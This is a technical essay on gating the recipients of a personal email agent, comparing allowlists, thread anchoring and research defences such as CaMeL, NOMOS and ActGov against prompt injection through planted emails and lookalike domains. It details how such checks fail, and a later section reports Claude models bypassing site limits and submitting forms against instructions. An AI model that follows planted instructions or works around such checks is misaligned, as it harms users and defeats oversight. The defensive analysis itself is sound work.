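Suppose Ana's list has three exact entries: her sister Marta at `marta@mail.example`, the dentist's front desk at `desk@brightsmile.example`, and her landlord at `peter.holm@holmlettings.example`. Marta uses a public email provider. The agent submits messages to four addresses.

| Address submitted | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `Marta <MARTA@mail.example>` | Allow | In lower case, it is the same as Marta's entry |
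| `marta+photos@mail.example` | Hold | The gate has no information on how this provider treats tags |
| `billing@brightsmile.example` | Hold | Ana listed only the front desk |
| `Peter Holm <peter.holm@holrnlettings.example>` | Hold | The domain has "rn" where the landlord's has "m" |

Ana could reasonably fix the second and third cases by adding the tagged address and replacing the front desk's entry with the practice's whole domain, since the practice controls who has an address there.

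The fourth address could come from a fraudster who registered the domain and wrote to Ana posing as her landlord, perhaps to ask for a copy of her bank statement. An agent that takes the address from that email will copy it without error, and the familiar name will make it look right, but neither affects the exact comparison.

### Taking reply recipients from the original message

Thread anchoring means that code fills in the recipients of a reply, and the model writes only the text. In Nylas' version, the code fetches the message the agent is answering and makes the addresses in its From and Reply-To fields the only permitted recipients. A hidden instruction in the email to copy the reply to another address fails because the model has no recipient field to fill in. The method also prevents an accidental reply to a whole mailing list. However, people in the original Cc line don't get the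 reply.

Thread anchoring doesn't help when the original sender is the attacker, because the attacker controls both From and Reply-To. If a stranger's email gets the model to include Ana's tenancy agreement in its answer, the code, working as designed, will address that answer to the stranger.

The result depends on how the gate combines the thread with the allowlist. Let $T$ be the addresses that the code takes from the original message. A strict gate permits only $A \cap T$, the addresses that are both on the list and in the thread. It would hold the reply to the stranger, as well as a reply to an email that appears to come from the landlord but has an unknown Reply-To address. A looser gate permits $A \cup T$, anyone on the list or in the thread. It would let the agent answer the plumber's questions without asking Ana, but everyone who emailed her would become a permitted recipient for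 that thread. A compromise is to count a thread participant only after Ana has written to that address herself.

The gate also needs a reliable way to identify which message the agent is replying to. If the model selects that message, hostile text can lead it to pick the attacker's email as the original and paste material from elsewhere into the reply. A program that starts the agent once for each incoming message can record the original before the model reads it.

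Recipients still need to be checked when an email has a reply header. Nylas classifies an outgoing message as a reply if the request names an earlier message or the email contains an In-Reply-To or References header. It suggests using this category to keep an agent within its existing threads. However, the category doesn't depend on the recipients, so an email to a new address still counts as a reply if it has one of those headers.

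Much ordinary mail isn't a reply. In *Ranking Users for Intelligent Message Addressing*, Carvalho and Cohen studied 36 employees of Enron, an energy company whose email US regulators made public after its accounting fraud. Judging by matching subject lines, 29% of the test messages continued an earlier thread. For the rest, the gate needs a list from another source, such as Ana's mail history or, in some designs, the request she has just made.

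### Filling the list from sent mail

Ana's sent folder is a good place to find candidates because it shows whom she has chosen to write to. If her habits resemble those of office workers, a short list would cover much of the mail she sends. In *Behavioral Profiles for Advanced Email Features*, Karagiannis and Vojnović analysed about 315 million messages from three months of email at a company with more than 100,000 employees. For half of the employees, the ten most frequent correspondents accounted for over 60% of the emails they sent.

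The remaining mail went to many people. The median employee wrote to about 190 colleagues in the three months, partly because the count included every member of a mailing list. When the researchers counted only pairs who had exchanged at least 15 emails, or roughly one a week, the median fell to 21. A list of about 20 people is short enough for an owner to read before approving it.

There is little research on how often people write to someone new, but the Enron data give an upper limit. According to Carvalho and Cohen, the 36 employees had sent an average of 1,267 messages to 378 different recipients. Each recipient can be new only once, so at most 378 of the 1,267 messages, or 30%, included a first contact. The true share was lower because one message can go to several new recipients and some people who look new had received mail before the records began. If Ana's agent sent ten emails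 a day at that rate, the gate would hold no more than three for a new recipient. An agent that mostly books tradespeople and restaurants could write to new recipients more often.

#### Ranking the candidates

A simple count of sent messages would favour a former landlord over the current one. Roth and colleagues developed a score called Interactions Rank, which takes account of how often and how recently two parties exchanged mail, and who wrote to whom:

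$$IR = \omega_{out} \sum_{i \in I_{out}} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{(t_{now}-t(i))/\lambda} + \sum_{i \in I_{in}} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{(t_{now}-t(i))/\lambda}$$

Here $I_{out}$ contains the emails the owner sent to a contact or group, $I_{in}$ contains the emails received, and $t(i)$ is the time of email $i$. An email's weight halves every $\lambda$. The factor $\omega_{out}$ gives sent mail extra weight, because writing to someone is stronger evidence of a relationship than receiving mail from them.

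The score is better suited to autocomplete than to deciding whom an agent may email. Suppose $\lambda$ is 30 days and $\omega_{out}$ is 5. If Ana and her sister email each other once a week, the sister scores about 40. A shop that emails Ana every day scores about 44, even though Ana has never replied. A higher $\omega_{out}$ would put the sister first, but a stranger could still raise his own score by sending more mail, so a score used for an allowlist should ignore received mail.

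Roth and colleagues tested whether a program could use past groups to predict the recipients of 10,000 real emails, each with 3 to 25 recipients. They gave the program a few recipients of each email and had it predict the rest. The best methods used both the overlap with past groups and Interactions Rank, and did clearly better than methods that ignored either one.

The same program powered a Gmail feature called "Got the wrong Bob?". It removed each recipient in turn and checked whether the others would have suggested that person. If not, it looked for a contact with a similar name who fitted better. The method needs several recipients, so it could not catch an email sent to a single wrong address. Only a little over 10% of Gmail messages had more than one recipient.

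#### What past mail reveals about mistakes

In *Preventing Information Leaks in Email*, Carvalho and Cohen (2007) tried to find the one unintended recipient of a message. Real examples were scarce, so they added a wrong recipient to more than 1,100 real messages from 20 Enron employees. To imitate a bad autocomplete suggestion, they chose someone from the sender's past correspondence whose address began with the same three letters as a real recipient's, or fewer if no address matched all three.

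Choosing at random found the unintended recipient 41% of the time. Comparing the text with earlier mail to each recipient raised this to 56%. Adding how often the sender had exchanged mail with each person raised it to 80%, and adding which people usually appeared together raised it to 81%. Frequency produced the largest gain, which supports leaving rare correspondents off an automatic list.

The researchers also found two real leaks, in emails with 20 and 44 recipients. Their program missed both in all 100 runs. Both wrong addresses were new to the sender's mail, whereas every simulated leak involved a familiar address. After the researchers added unfamiliar addresses to the training examples, the program identified the first leak in about 90% of runs. It identified the second in 25%, because that email had four unfamiliar recipients and the program could not tell them apart. The change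 also lowered accuracy on the simulated leaks to 76%.

An allowlist made from past mail would have held both real leaks, because neither address would have been on it. It would have done much worse on the simulated leaks, allowing all of them if the list included everyone in the sender's past correspondence. Two real cases are too few to show which kind of mistake is more common. The study also can't show how often such a program would raise false alarms, because every test message contained a mistake.

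A reasonable way to build Ana's list is to search the past year's sent mail for people she has written to several times, remove automatic addresses such as "noreply", and have her approve the rest. The search should skip anything the agent sent, or its own mistakes could become permitted recipients. Before an agent goes live, Nylas also recommends having it write messages without sending them for at least 14 days while someone checks the intended recipients by hand. This would also show which of Ana's regular correspondents are missing from the list.

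### Recipient limits in plain language

Some products generate the rule from a written description. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes a feature called action constraints (formerly Connector Action Constraints). The person building an agent opens a connected app's settings and describes a limit in ordinary words, for example that emails may go only to recipients at openai.com. The software generates a rule, which the builder reviews and saves. The builder can also request the rule in conversation while creating the agent.

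OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) distinguishes these from parameter constraints, which administrators set for the whole workspace. According to OpenAI, code enforces the parameter constraints, and the model receives them before it acts. If a user asks for something a constraint forbids, ChatGPT can explain the limit and help the user change the request. Ana's gate would instead hold the plumber's message for her decision.

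The review is necessary because a short instruction like "Only email people at our company" doesn't specify whether the limit covers Cc and Bcc, or whether an address at a subdomain counts. A text pattern can also be too loose. One that only looks for "@openai.com" would accept `x@openai.com.evil.example`, which belongs to whoever owns evil.example. A builder who tests only a permitted address and an obvious stranger would miss this, so the test should include addresses that almost match and a message sent to both permitted and forbidden recipients.

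An action constraint limits the requests an agent can make to an app but does not filter what the app returns. In OpenAI's example, an agent blocked from searching email for the word "confidential" can still receive an email that contains it. Likewise, an agent with a recipient constraint can still read everything it could read before. The constraint works alongside approvals, which by default apply to every action that writes or sends. If the builder turns approvals off, the constraint may be the only check on where mail goes.

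### Keeping the list up to date

Only Ana should be able to change her list, and she should do so on a screen that the agent cannot operate. The same restriction has to cover anything the list depends on, especially her contacts. Most additions to the list will come from her decisions on held messages.

Suppose the entry for the landlord points to his contact card, and the agent has permission to edit contacts. A fraudster writes, "Peter here, this is my new address." The agent updates the card, and the gate sends the next complaint to the fraudster, even though the allowlist hasn't changed. The gate can prevent this by storing the address when Ana approves a contact and requiring her approval again if the card changes. For a group label, it should store the members' addresses and require new approval if the group changes. An entry for "all my contacts" is riskier, since some mail services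 automatically save everyone the owner writes to.

In an organisation, more people may be able to edit an agent than its owner expects. OpenAI lets the owner of a workspace agent give edit access to colleagues or whole groups, and new members of a group get this access automatically. Editors can configure supported apps and publish new versions, so an owner who relies on a recipient constraint should keep the group of editors small and check the agent's version history.

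Nylas stores lists separately from rules, so someone who can't program can update the addresses without changing the logic. It also records each check, including the normalised recipients, the rules that matched and whether the gate blocked the message, which helps an owner find out why a harmless email never arrived. Nylas says one list can serve both incoming and outgoing rules, but sharing a list would be a mistake for Ana if her agent obeys requests from anyone on the incoming list.

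Entries also go out of date. ClickZ's *Study Finds Nearly One-Third of Email Addresses Change Each Year* reports a survey that put the rate at 31% a year, and attributes the changes to new providers, new jobs and attempts to escape spam. That rate is probably too high for personal addresses now, because the survey dates from a time when many people got their address from their internet provider, but people still lose work addresses when they change jobs.

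An expiry date limits the damage. Ana's gate could remove an entry if she has not personally written to the address for a year, then hold the next message to that address. The agent's messages should not extend the period, because a monthly reminder to a dead address would keep the entry on the list indefinitely. A bounced message should suspend the entry immediately.

An abandoned domain is more dangerous than a dead mailbox. If the dental practice closes and stops paying for brightsmile.example, anyone can register the name after it lapses and receive all mail sent there. Messages would no longer bounce, and both an exact entry and a domain entry would still match. The gate can look up the domain's registration date and hold the message if that date is later than the date the entry was added. This catches a domain that lapsed and was registered again, but it usually misses one that was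 transferred to a new owner before lapsing, because the original registration date usually stays the same.

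## Can the list of permitted recipients be worked out from each task?

A fixed allowlist permits the same recipients whatever task Ana gives her agent, so it can be too broad for one task and too narrow for another. When she asks the agent to tell the dentist that she can't come on Tuesday, the list also lets it email her sister, who has nothing to do with the appointment. When she asks it to write to a plumber who isn't on the list, the send gate holds the message she just requested.

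The alternative is to derive the permitted recipients from each request. Let $Q$ be the set of addresses that a request justifies. For the dentist errand, $Q$ contains only the front desk's address, so the gate would hold a message to the sister. If Ana types a plumber's address into her request, $Q$ contains that address and the gate can send the message without requiring her approval. Her fixed list then serves mainly as an address book that software uses to turn "the dentist" into an address she has already approved.

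Many requests describe a recipient without giving an address. Suppose Ana's boiler breaks down and she phones a plumber, who emails her a quote the same day. She tells the agent, "Send the boiler photos to the plumber who quoted today." She has never written to him, so his address appears only in his email, and anyone can send her an email that looks like a quote. The software needs the address's provenance, the record of where it came from, to decide whether the address belongs in $Q$.

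### Permissions written from the request alone

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a Google research system that writes a new policy for each request. A language model separate from the agent receives the request, the tool documentation, and whatever context the developer trusts, such as the user's name, the date and folder names. It never receives the text of incoming mail, so a hostile email cannot influence the policy. For each tool, the model specifies whether the agent may use it, what conditions the arguments must meet, and why. Ordinary code then checks every call against the policy. If a call fails the check, the code returns the reason to the agent, which can try something else or ask the user to confirm.

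In one example, a user called Alice asks the agent to find unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The policy lets the agent send mail if the sender is Alice, the recipient's address is at work.com and the subject contains "urgent". It forbids deleting mail.

The written reason in the example policy limits recipients to people on Alice's work email list, but the condition accepts anyone at work.com. As printed, it also accepts `x@work.com.evil.example`. Developers can show users the policy for approval before the agent starts, but a user who read only the reason would think the rule was stricter than the one the code enforces. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts, possibly automated ones, to check that the reason and the condition agree.

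The researchers tested Conseca on 20 invented tasks involving files and email, using Gemini 1.5 Pro and averaging the results over five runs. The agent completed 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed none with a fixed policy that forbade all changes. The researchers also planted an email telling the agent to forward messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to categorise mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. A single planted email is weak evidence of security, but the test shows that Conseca can permit an action for one request and refuse it for another.

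Conseca has to write its policy before the agent reads any mail, so, as Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge, it cannot predict the actions needed for a request such as "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email". The boiler request has the same problem. A developer could let the policy model see the addresses of people who have emailed Ana, but a stranger could choose an address with an instruction hidden in it. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest trusting addresses from a monitored domain, which would help with colleagues' addresses but not a plumber's.

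Progent, another system in which a model writes permissions for each request, can fail when the request omits the recipient. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, tested it on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a public test suite that plants hostile instructions in the material an agent reads. Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 46.5% to 5.6%. Of the 16 attacks that still succeeded, 12 came from two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill without giving the account number, and four came from refunds whose recipient the agent had to find in the transaction history. Permissions based on the user's words could not restrict the account in any of these tasks, so they allowed the attacker's account number.

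### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps track of values that the agent finds along the way. It builds on Simon Willison's "dual LLM" pattern, in which one model plans the task without seeing untrusted text, and a second model reads that text but cannot call tools. CaMeL's planning model turns the user's request into a program written in a limited form of Python. For the boiler request, the program might look like this:

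```
quote   = find_quote(mail_received_today)
address = quote.sender
photos  = find_files("boiler")
send(to = address, attachments = photos)
```

The program fixes the control flow, meaning which steps run and in what order, so an email demanding Ana's bank statement cannot add a step. Incoming mail can still affect the data flow, meaning the values that pass from one step to the next. If `find_quote` picks a fraudster's email, `address` will contain the fraudster's address.

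CaMeL therefore runs the program in its own interpreter, which gives each value labels, called capabilities, that record its origin and permitted uses. Before `send` runs, a rule can check the label on `address` and stop the message if the address came from an email. It can do this even if the fraudster's message looks ordinary, because the rule doesn't depend on the wording.

The main drawback is less flexibility, because the planning model must write the program before anyone has read the mail. Estimates of the loss vary widely. According to Yu and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks in its headline configuration in its own evaluation, compared with 84% without a defence, and lost between 3 and 32 percentage points across six model configurations.

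Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, got much lower figures after adapting CaMeL to their own test pipeline. It completed 18% to 31% of AgentDojo's tasks when there was no attack. It completed none of the tasks in AgentDyn, a newer suite in which the agent often has to take a legitimate target or instruction from outside content. The adaptation may explain part of the gap, but Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, also cite a score of zero on AgentDyn from the researchers who built it. Much of a personal agent's work resembles AgentDyn's tasks, because the next step often depends on what somebody has written.

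### Checking where an address came from

Other systems let the agent plan as it goes, and they check provenance when it tries to act. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) represents the agent's session as a database. Every tool has a table for its inputs and another for its outputs, and a proposed email is a new row in the table of outgoing mail. Before the software adds the row and sends the email, it checks rules about where the recipient's address came from. A model writes these rules for each task, in one of three forms.

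| What the request provides | Rule for the recipient |
|---|---|
| An address | The recipient must be that address |
| A place to find the address, such as a received email | The address must appear in text the agent read there, and a model must find no planted instruction in that text |
| No reason to contact anyone | The software refuses every recipient |

The last rule is stricter than Ana's allowlist. If she asked the agent only to buy a watch, it could not email even her sister.

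The boiler request needs the second rule, which stops the agent from inventing an address or using one from an unrelated source. But a fraudster's address also appears in Ana's mail, so the provenance check alone would accept it. Protection then depends on the model that looks for planted instructions.

When a call breaks a rule, the software reports which condition failed and where the agent may look for an acceptable value. On AgentDyn, this specific feedback raised task success by 6.5% compared with no defence. A generic error message lowered it by 10.5%, and ending the session at the first violation lowered it by 36.2%. Attack success was close to zero with all three, so the feedback helped by getting the agent back to its task. Ana's gate could similarly report that the agent took an address from the wrong email, provided the agent could not use the hint to approve its own choice.

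The rules leave a serious gap for email because they don't restrict Cc and Bcc. The software cannot handle a field that holds a list, so the researchers instructed the policy-writing model to restrict only the main recipient field. A mailbox would still need a send gate that checks Cc and Bcc. The researchers also manually checked the rules that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote, so the results partly reflect human work.

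Agent-Sentry, described by Sequeira and Iqbal, learns normal behaviour from earlier runs. For each argument in a tool call, the agent reports the value's source and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. A classifier compares the resulting pattern with past runs and allows the call, blocks it or marks it as ambiguous. For an ambiguous call, the software checks whether the sensitive values are already known and come from trusted sources. If that check is inconclusive, a second model compares the action with the user's request and a short excerpt of the relevant text.

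In an email program, Agent-Sentry treats saved contacts and drafts as trusted sources and received mail as untrusted. That division is reasonable only if the agent cannot edit the contacts. The provenance reports also come from the agent itself, which a hostile email may already have misled, so Sequeira and Iqbal do not fully trust them on their own. If Ana is a new user, Agent-Sentry also has no earlier runs from which to learn that sending photos to tradespeople is normal for her.

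### Rules compiled from a written policy

NOMOS, a system built by Yu and colleagues, applies the same rules to every task. An organisation writes its policy in ordinary language, and software converts it into checks that run before each tool call. The software splits the policy into clauses, has a language model propose rules for each clause five times, and keeps only the rules that win a majority vote. Code then repairs or rejects rules that could not work, such as those that refer to an argument the tool does not have.

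The finished gate does not call a model. Its decisions depend on the user's own messages and on fields in real tool results, not on the agent's claims. If a hostile email leads the agent to claim that Ana has approved a transfer, that claim does not affect the gate's decision.

The main rule for AgentDojo's banking tasks permits payments only to people whom the user has named or who appear in the transaction history. The agent tried to use the attacker's account or password in 122 of 288 attack runs, and the gate blocked it every time. An equivalent rule for Ana would permit email only to addresses that she typed or had written to before.

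The rule also blocked a payment the user wanted. The user had asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the correct account number appeared only in that file, so NOMOS refused it along with the attacker's. The plumber is in the same position as this payee, because his address appears only in what he sent. When there was no attack, the rule lowered task completion across AgentDojo's four suites by between 5 percentage points, for travel, and as many as 76. Yu and colleagues attribute nearly all of this variation to whether legitimate tasks involve targets the agent finds by reading.

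A gate that relies on history can also be too permissive. In 8 of the 288 attack runs, the agent followed an injected instruction to pay someone already in the transaction history, and the gate allowed the payment even though the user had not asked for it. A mail gate based on past correspondence would likewise let a hostile email trigger a message to Ana's sister while the agent was handling an errand about the dentist.

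#### Rules bound to the wrong check

A rule can express a sensible clause and still fail because the software attaches it to the wrong tool or the wrong test. Yu and colleagues found several cases:

- In a retail test, the clause "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until authentication. The blocked tools included the two that perform authentication, so no conversation could proceed.
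- In a telecoms test, a clause required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiled rule instead prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue, and would have refused 47 of the 49 requests made in successful runs.
- In AgentDojo's Slack tasks, a rule against unknown recipients read only an argument called `recipient`. When a tool used another name for that argument, the rule found no value and let the call through. Attacks went ahead in 15 of 105 runs.

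The first case is easy to notice because everything stops. The Slack case is more dangerous for a recipient check because all harmless messages go through, so the owner has no reason to suspect a fault. The researchers replaced the test with one that checked every argument that could name a target. This stopped all 15 attacks, but the broader test also refused many legitimate targets, reducing the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 57.1% to 14.3%.

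Without its automatic checks, NOMOS would have produced 14 rules for an airline test and 5 for the retail test, of which 8 and 3 respectively could not work. The checks caught the retail fault, but the faulty telecoms rule passed because it was valid in form. Yu and colleagues found the telecoms fault by replaying the rules against recordings of earlier sessions. Ana could similarly test a new recipient rule on mail she has already sent and look for refusals that make no sense.

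AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote them. They acknowledge that several clauses for the Slack, travel and workspace tasks name things the attacks target, which makes the low attack rates there less persuasive. The airline and retail tests came with their own policies. NOMOS reduced the share of state-changing calls that broke the rules from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline tests and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the retail tests.

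### Rules that ask when the source is uncertain

ActGov, the system Zhang and colleagues propose, can require approval when a value has a doubtful origin. It has three kinds of rule. Task permissions limit the agent to the tools and resources a request needs. Hard invariants, such as a ban on outgoing actions that derive from injected content, apply in every task. Procedural obligations set a condition that must be met before an action can proceed in less certain cases, such as when an address is of unclear origin or the link between the request and the target is weak. The instructions for writing ActGov's policies list four outcomes: allow, deny, require approval and escalate.

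ActGov converts each proposed call into a form with a fixed set of possible answers. Code can fill in some fields, such as whether an approval is outstanding. A model fills in those that require reading, such as whether an address came from the user or from an untrusted email. Code then applies the rules to the completed form. Before deployment, a program called Z3 checks whether any possible combination of answers would satisfy the rules and still violate a security requirement.

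The Z3 search can show that the rules are consistent with those requirements, but it cannot show that the model will fill in the form correctly. If the model records a fraudster's address as one that Ana supplied, the rules will approve it.

ActGov also does badly on tasks unlike those used to develop its rules. With DeepSeek-v4-pro and no attack, the agent completed 60.0% of AgentDyn tasks using rules developed on AgentDyn, but only 10.0% using rules developed on AgentDojo. On AgentDojo tasks, it completed 75.5% using rules developed on AgentDojo and 22.4% using rules developed on AgentDyn. No attacks succeeded in either transfer test, but an agent that fails nine tasks in ten is of little use. Even the higher figures may be optimistic, because the researchers divided combinations of tasks and attacks between development and testing, so the same user task could appear in both.

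### Comparing the 2026 results

The four systems from 2026 all stopped most attacks in their main tests. In the table, "before" means without the defence, and completion rates are for runs without an attack unless noted.

| Study | Test | Successful attacks | Legitimate work completed | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summers and colleagues | AgentDyn, with Qwen3 235B | 0% | 61% of tasks, under attack | A model writes rules for each task, and some rules call a model |
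| Yu and colleagues | AgentDojo banking, with Gemma 4 26B | 46.5% before, 0% after | 79.2% before, 70.8% after | Microseconds per call, with no model |
| Sequeira and Iqbal | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | Blocked 94.3% of those that would have succeeded | Allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs | A model judges calls that the first two checks cannot settle |
| Zhang and colleagues | AgentDyn, with four models | 3.6–11.1% before, 0.4–0.7% after | 46.7–76.7% before, 43.3–66.7% after | A model fills in part of the form for each call |
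| Zhang and colleagues | AgentDojo, with four models | 3.1–6.9% before, 0% after | 65.3–87.8% before, 61.2–75.5% after | A model fills in part of the form for each call |

The results in these rows can't be ranked against each other. Attacks succeeded in at most 11.1% of Zhang and colleagues' undefended AgentDyn runs. Summers and colleagues tested mostly different models on the same suite and report that their defence lowered attack success by an average of 40.9%. Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of the injections that work against an undefended agent, so about one in 18 of them would still get through.

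Systems differ in when they need model calls and human work. NOMOS needed 40 model calls to compile its airline policy, which cost $1.02 with a commercial model, and each later check cost almost nothing. A comparable system that had a model review each state-changing call made the test sessions 74% longer. ActGov's main policies took ten rounds of drafting by GPT-5.5 and a human review. An automated version, with less training data and DeepSeek-v4-pro writing the rules, completed 53.3% of AgentDyn tasks when there was no attack, compared with 60.0% for the reviewed rules.

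Attack success and task completion also do not measure how often a system would interrupt its owner or whether the owner would give the right answer, both of which Ana would care about.

### A model that judges each call

Google's semantic governance policies use a model to decide directly whether to allow each tool call. An administrator writes rules in plain language, and the software does not translate them into code. According to Google Cloud, a gateway intercepts each tool call an agent's model proposes, and a judge model compares it with the user's request, the conversation so far and the written rules. The call goes ahead only if it fits both the request and the rules. The check on the user's intention works even when the administrator has written no rules.

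Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* gives Google's example of a finance team's agent that can search files and send email. One rule allows quarterly results to go only to example.com addresses until the company announces its earnings. The judge permits an email to the company's controller and denies one to an outside investor with a personal Gmail address copied. In another case, a document contains hidden instructions to delete draft forecasts, and the judge denies the deletion because the user never asked for it.

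A domain allowlist would reach the same decisions about those two emails. But a model judge can apply the rule only to messages that contain unreleased results, so the agent could still send the investor an invitation to lunch. A fixed rule would have to hold both messages or allow both. Google advises administrators to put details such as the earnings date in the agent's instructions, because the judge can't apply the rule correctly without them.

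Deepti Sehrawat, a Google engineer, warns, "Because verdicts come from an LLM, which is probabilistic, they may vary." The same email could therefore pass one time and fail the next. Google recommends reviewing the judge's decisions in a trial mode before enforcing them, and using other controls too. The judge does not evaluate streamed responses, which a model delivers piece by piece, so an organisation that relies on it has to make sure its agents don't stream responses.

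The intent check is least informative when the request is vague. If a user asks for a calendar summary, a judge can easily see that sending an email doesn't fit the request. In an example from Google Cloud, a user, Jordan, tells an agent to read new emails each morning and "process what you can". Sasha then sends an email with instructions to forward all incoming mail to an outside address. Jordan's request covers almost any action, so the judge has to work out what Jordan would have wanted. Such a request doesn't give a useful set $Q$ either, so a fixed recipient list would be the safer control.

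The feature is a preview for organisations that run agents on Google's cloud, so Ana could not simply turn it on for her personal mailbox. Its judge can only allow or deny, and does not hold a message for a person to approve. After a denial, the agent receives an explanation that it can pass on to the user.

### The boiler photos

Suppose two emails about Ana's boiler arrive on the same day. One is the plumber's quote, and the other is from a fraudster who has guessed that she needs a repair, perhaps because she asked for recommendations in a public forum. The fraudster's email gives a plausible price and contains no instructions for an AI agent. The agent may choose either email as the quote Ana meant.

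The table shows how each design would handle the two addresses. The entries are inferences from how the systems work, because the published tests do not include this request.

| Rule | Plumber's address | Fraudster's address |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's fixed list | Hold | Hold |
| Conseca | Deny, unless the policy permits any recipient | The same |
| CaMeL, with a rule against recipients taken from mail | Stop | Stop |
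| Environment Steering | Allow, if the model finds no planted instruction | Probably allow |
| NOMOS, with a rule for named or past recipients | Refuse | Refuse |
| Agent-Sentry | Probably leave it to the judge model | The same |
| ActGov | Require approval, if the form marks the source as uncertain | The same |
| Google's semantic governance | Probably allow | Probably allow |

The agent cannot tell the two addresses apart by provenance, because both came from emails Ana received that day. A rule that rejects untrusted sources would block both, while one that accepts any address found in the mail would allow both. A model might detect something odd in the fraudster's email, but a careful fraudster would leave few signs. Knowing which plumber Ana phoned would settle the question, but that may not be recorded anywhere the agent can read. Sequeira and Iqbal exclude this kind of problem from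 Agent-Sentry's aims, giving the example of a request to "pay the bill" when there are several invoices.

The gate therefore has to ask Ana whenever an address comes only from untrusted mail and her request does not identify it. This applies even if the agent found only one quote, because the genuine one may have gone to spam or not yet arrived. If a system can only allow or deny, a developer can treat a denial as the signal to hold the message and ask her. Ana would then get a question where NOMOS and CaMeL refuse, and she would still be protected from the fraudster.

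Ana can avoid the question by making her request more specific. If she types the plumber's address, the software can match it exactly. If she opens his quote and asks the agent to reply with the photos, thread anchoring can take the address from the open message. She might still choose the fraudster's email, but then she, rather than the agent, will have chosen the address. Either way, the address enters $Q$ for this errand only, so the plumber is not a permitted recipient when Ana next asks the agent to write to her dentist.

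## What should happen to a message addressed to someone not on the list?

Ana's agent has written an email to the plumber her landlord recommended, but his address, `tom@reedplumbing.example`, is not on her list. The send gate can drop the message silently, refuse it and give a reason, hold it until Ana decides, or send it and tell her afterwards.

### Four possible outcomes

| Outcome | What the agent learns | What Ana learns |
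|---|---|---|
| Silent block | Nothing, or a false report of success | Nothing |
| Explicit refusal | The gate did not send the message, and why | Whatever the agent passes on |
| Hold for approval | The message is waiting for a decision | Who would receive the message and what it contains |
| Send, with a notice or undo period | The message has gone, or soon will | The same, but perhaps too late to stop it |

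A silent block causes the most confusion. If the gate reports success, the agent tells Ana that it has contacted the plumber, and she waits for him without knowing that he never got the email. If the gate reports nothing, the agent can't tell a block from a network fault and will probably try again.

The argument for refusing silently is that an attacker can learn from visible refusals. Anthropic once accepted this argument for some safeguards on its Fable 5 model, then reversed its decision. In a June explanation quoted by Willison (2026), the company said that invisible safeguards could be narrower and raise few false alarms, whereas visible ones "can be probed, so they have to be robust". It concluded that it had made the wrong trade-off and that users should be able to see the safeguards. The argument is weaker still for an allowlist, which doesn't depend on secrecy. An attacker who learns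 that Ana's gate holds mail to strangers still can't add himself to her list. The refusal should not include the list, however, because he could use the names to choose whom to impersonate.

An explicit refusal is honest and doesn't require anyone to be available. It suits messages that Ana's approval couldn't fix, such as one with a malformed address. But refusing the email to the plumber would stop an errand Ana wants done, and she would have to write the email herself.

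Gmail's undo feature lets a person cancel a message for up to 30 seconds after pressing send. That works for someone who is still looking at the screen, but Ana may be asleep when her agent sends something. An hour's delay would help only if she saw the notice in time. Once another company's server has accepted the email, she can't reliably get it back. It is therefore best to hold the plumber's message, since the errand can continue but nothing is sent until she approves it.

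### How agents respond to restrictions

Some agents try to get around restrictions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models, acting on real websites, submitted forms they should not have, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed limits in their own web tools. Anthropic judges that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

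According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic describes most of this behaviour as persistence. When a model could not finish a task, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. Many of the tasks were unclear or impossible from the start. A mail agent is in a similar position when its owner has asked it to get a plumber and the gate blocks its message.

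In one evaluation, a model had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted forms several times because it expected another confirmation page. A mail agent could make the same mistake if its owner had turned approvals off and it assumed she would still review every message.

These cases involved websites rather than email, and they don't show how often agents behave this way. Anthropic has since added measures that detect and prevent such actions. According to Search Engine Journal, these measures blocked all the reported cases in tests. The company is also fixing or removing training environments that encourage Claude to get around restrictions.

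This is a reason for Ana's gate to give the agent a legitimate next step whenever it stops a message. In tests by Summers and colleagues, specific feedback raised task success and ending the session lowered it, which supports the same choice. The gate should also detect repeated attempts. If the agent resubmits the plumber's message under a different subject, or tries a second address for him, the gate could pause all the agent's mail to unlisted recipients until Ana has reviewed the attempts. The gate cannot prevent every workaround, since the agent might ask the landlord, who is on the list, to pass the message on to the plumber.

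### The states of a held message

A held message needs a record that survives a restart, because Ana may take hours to answer. The record has one of seven states.

| State | Meaning | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The agent has submitted the message | Held, if a recipient is not on the list |
| Held | The gate has stored a copy and asked Ana | Approved, edited, rejected or expired |
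| Edited | Ana or the agent has changed something | Held again, as a new version |
| Approved | Ana has accepted one exact version | Sent, or expired if the gate cannot send it in time |
| Rejected | Ana has said no | Nothing |
| Expired | The deadline has passed | Nothing |
| Sent | The mail provider has accepted the message | Nothing |

The plumber's server may reject the email a minute after it is marked "sent", so the gate should watch for a bounce and attach it to the same record.

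#### Approval of one exact version

Ana's approval should cover only what she saw. When she approves a message, the gate stores a cryptographic hash of all its recipients, the Reply-To address, the subject, the body in all its formats, and the attached files. In practice, changing any of these produces a different hash. Just before sending, the gate hashes the same parts of the outgoing message and continues only if the two hashes match.

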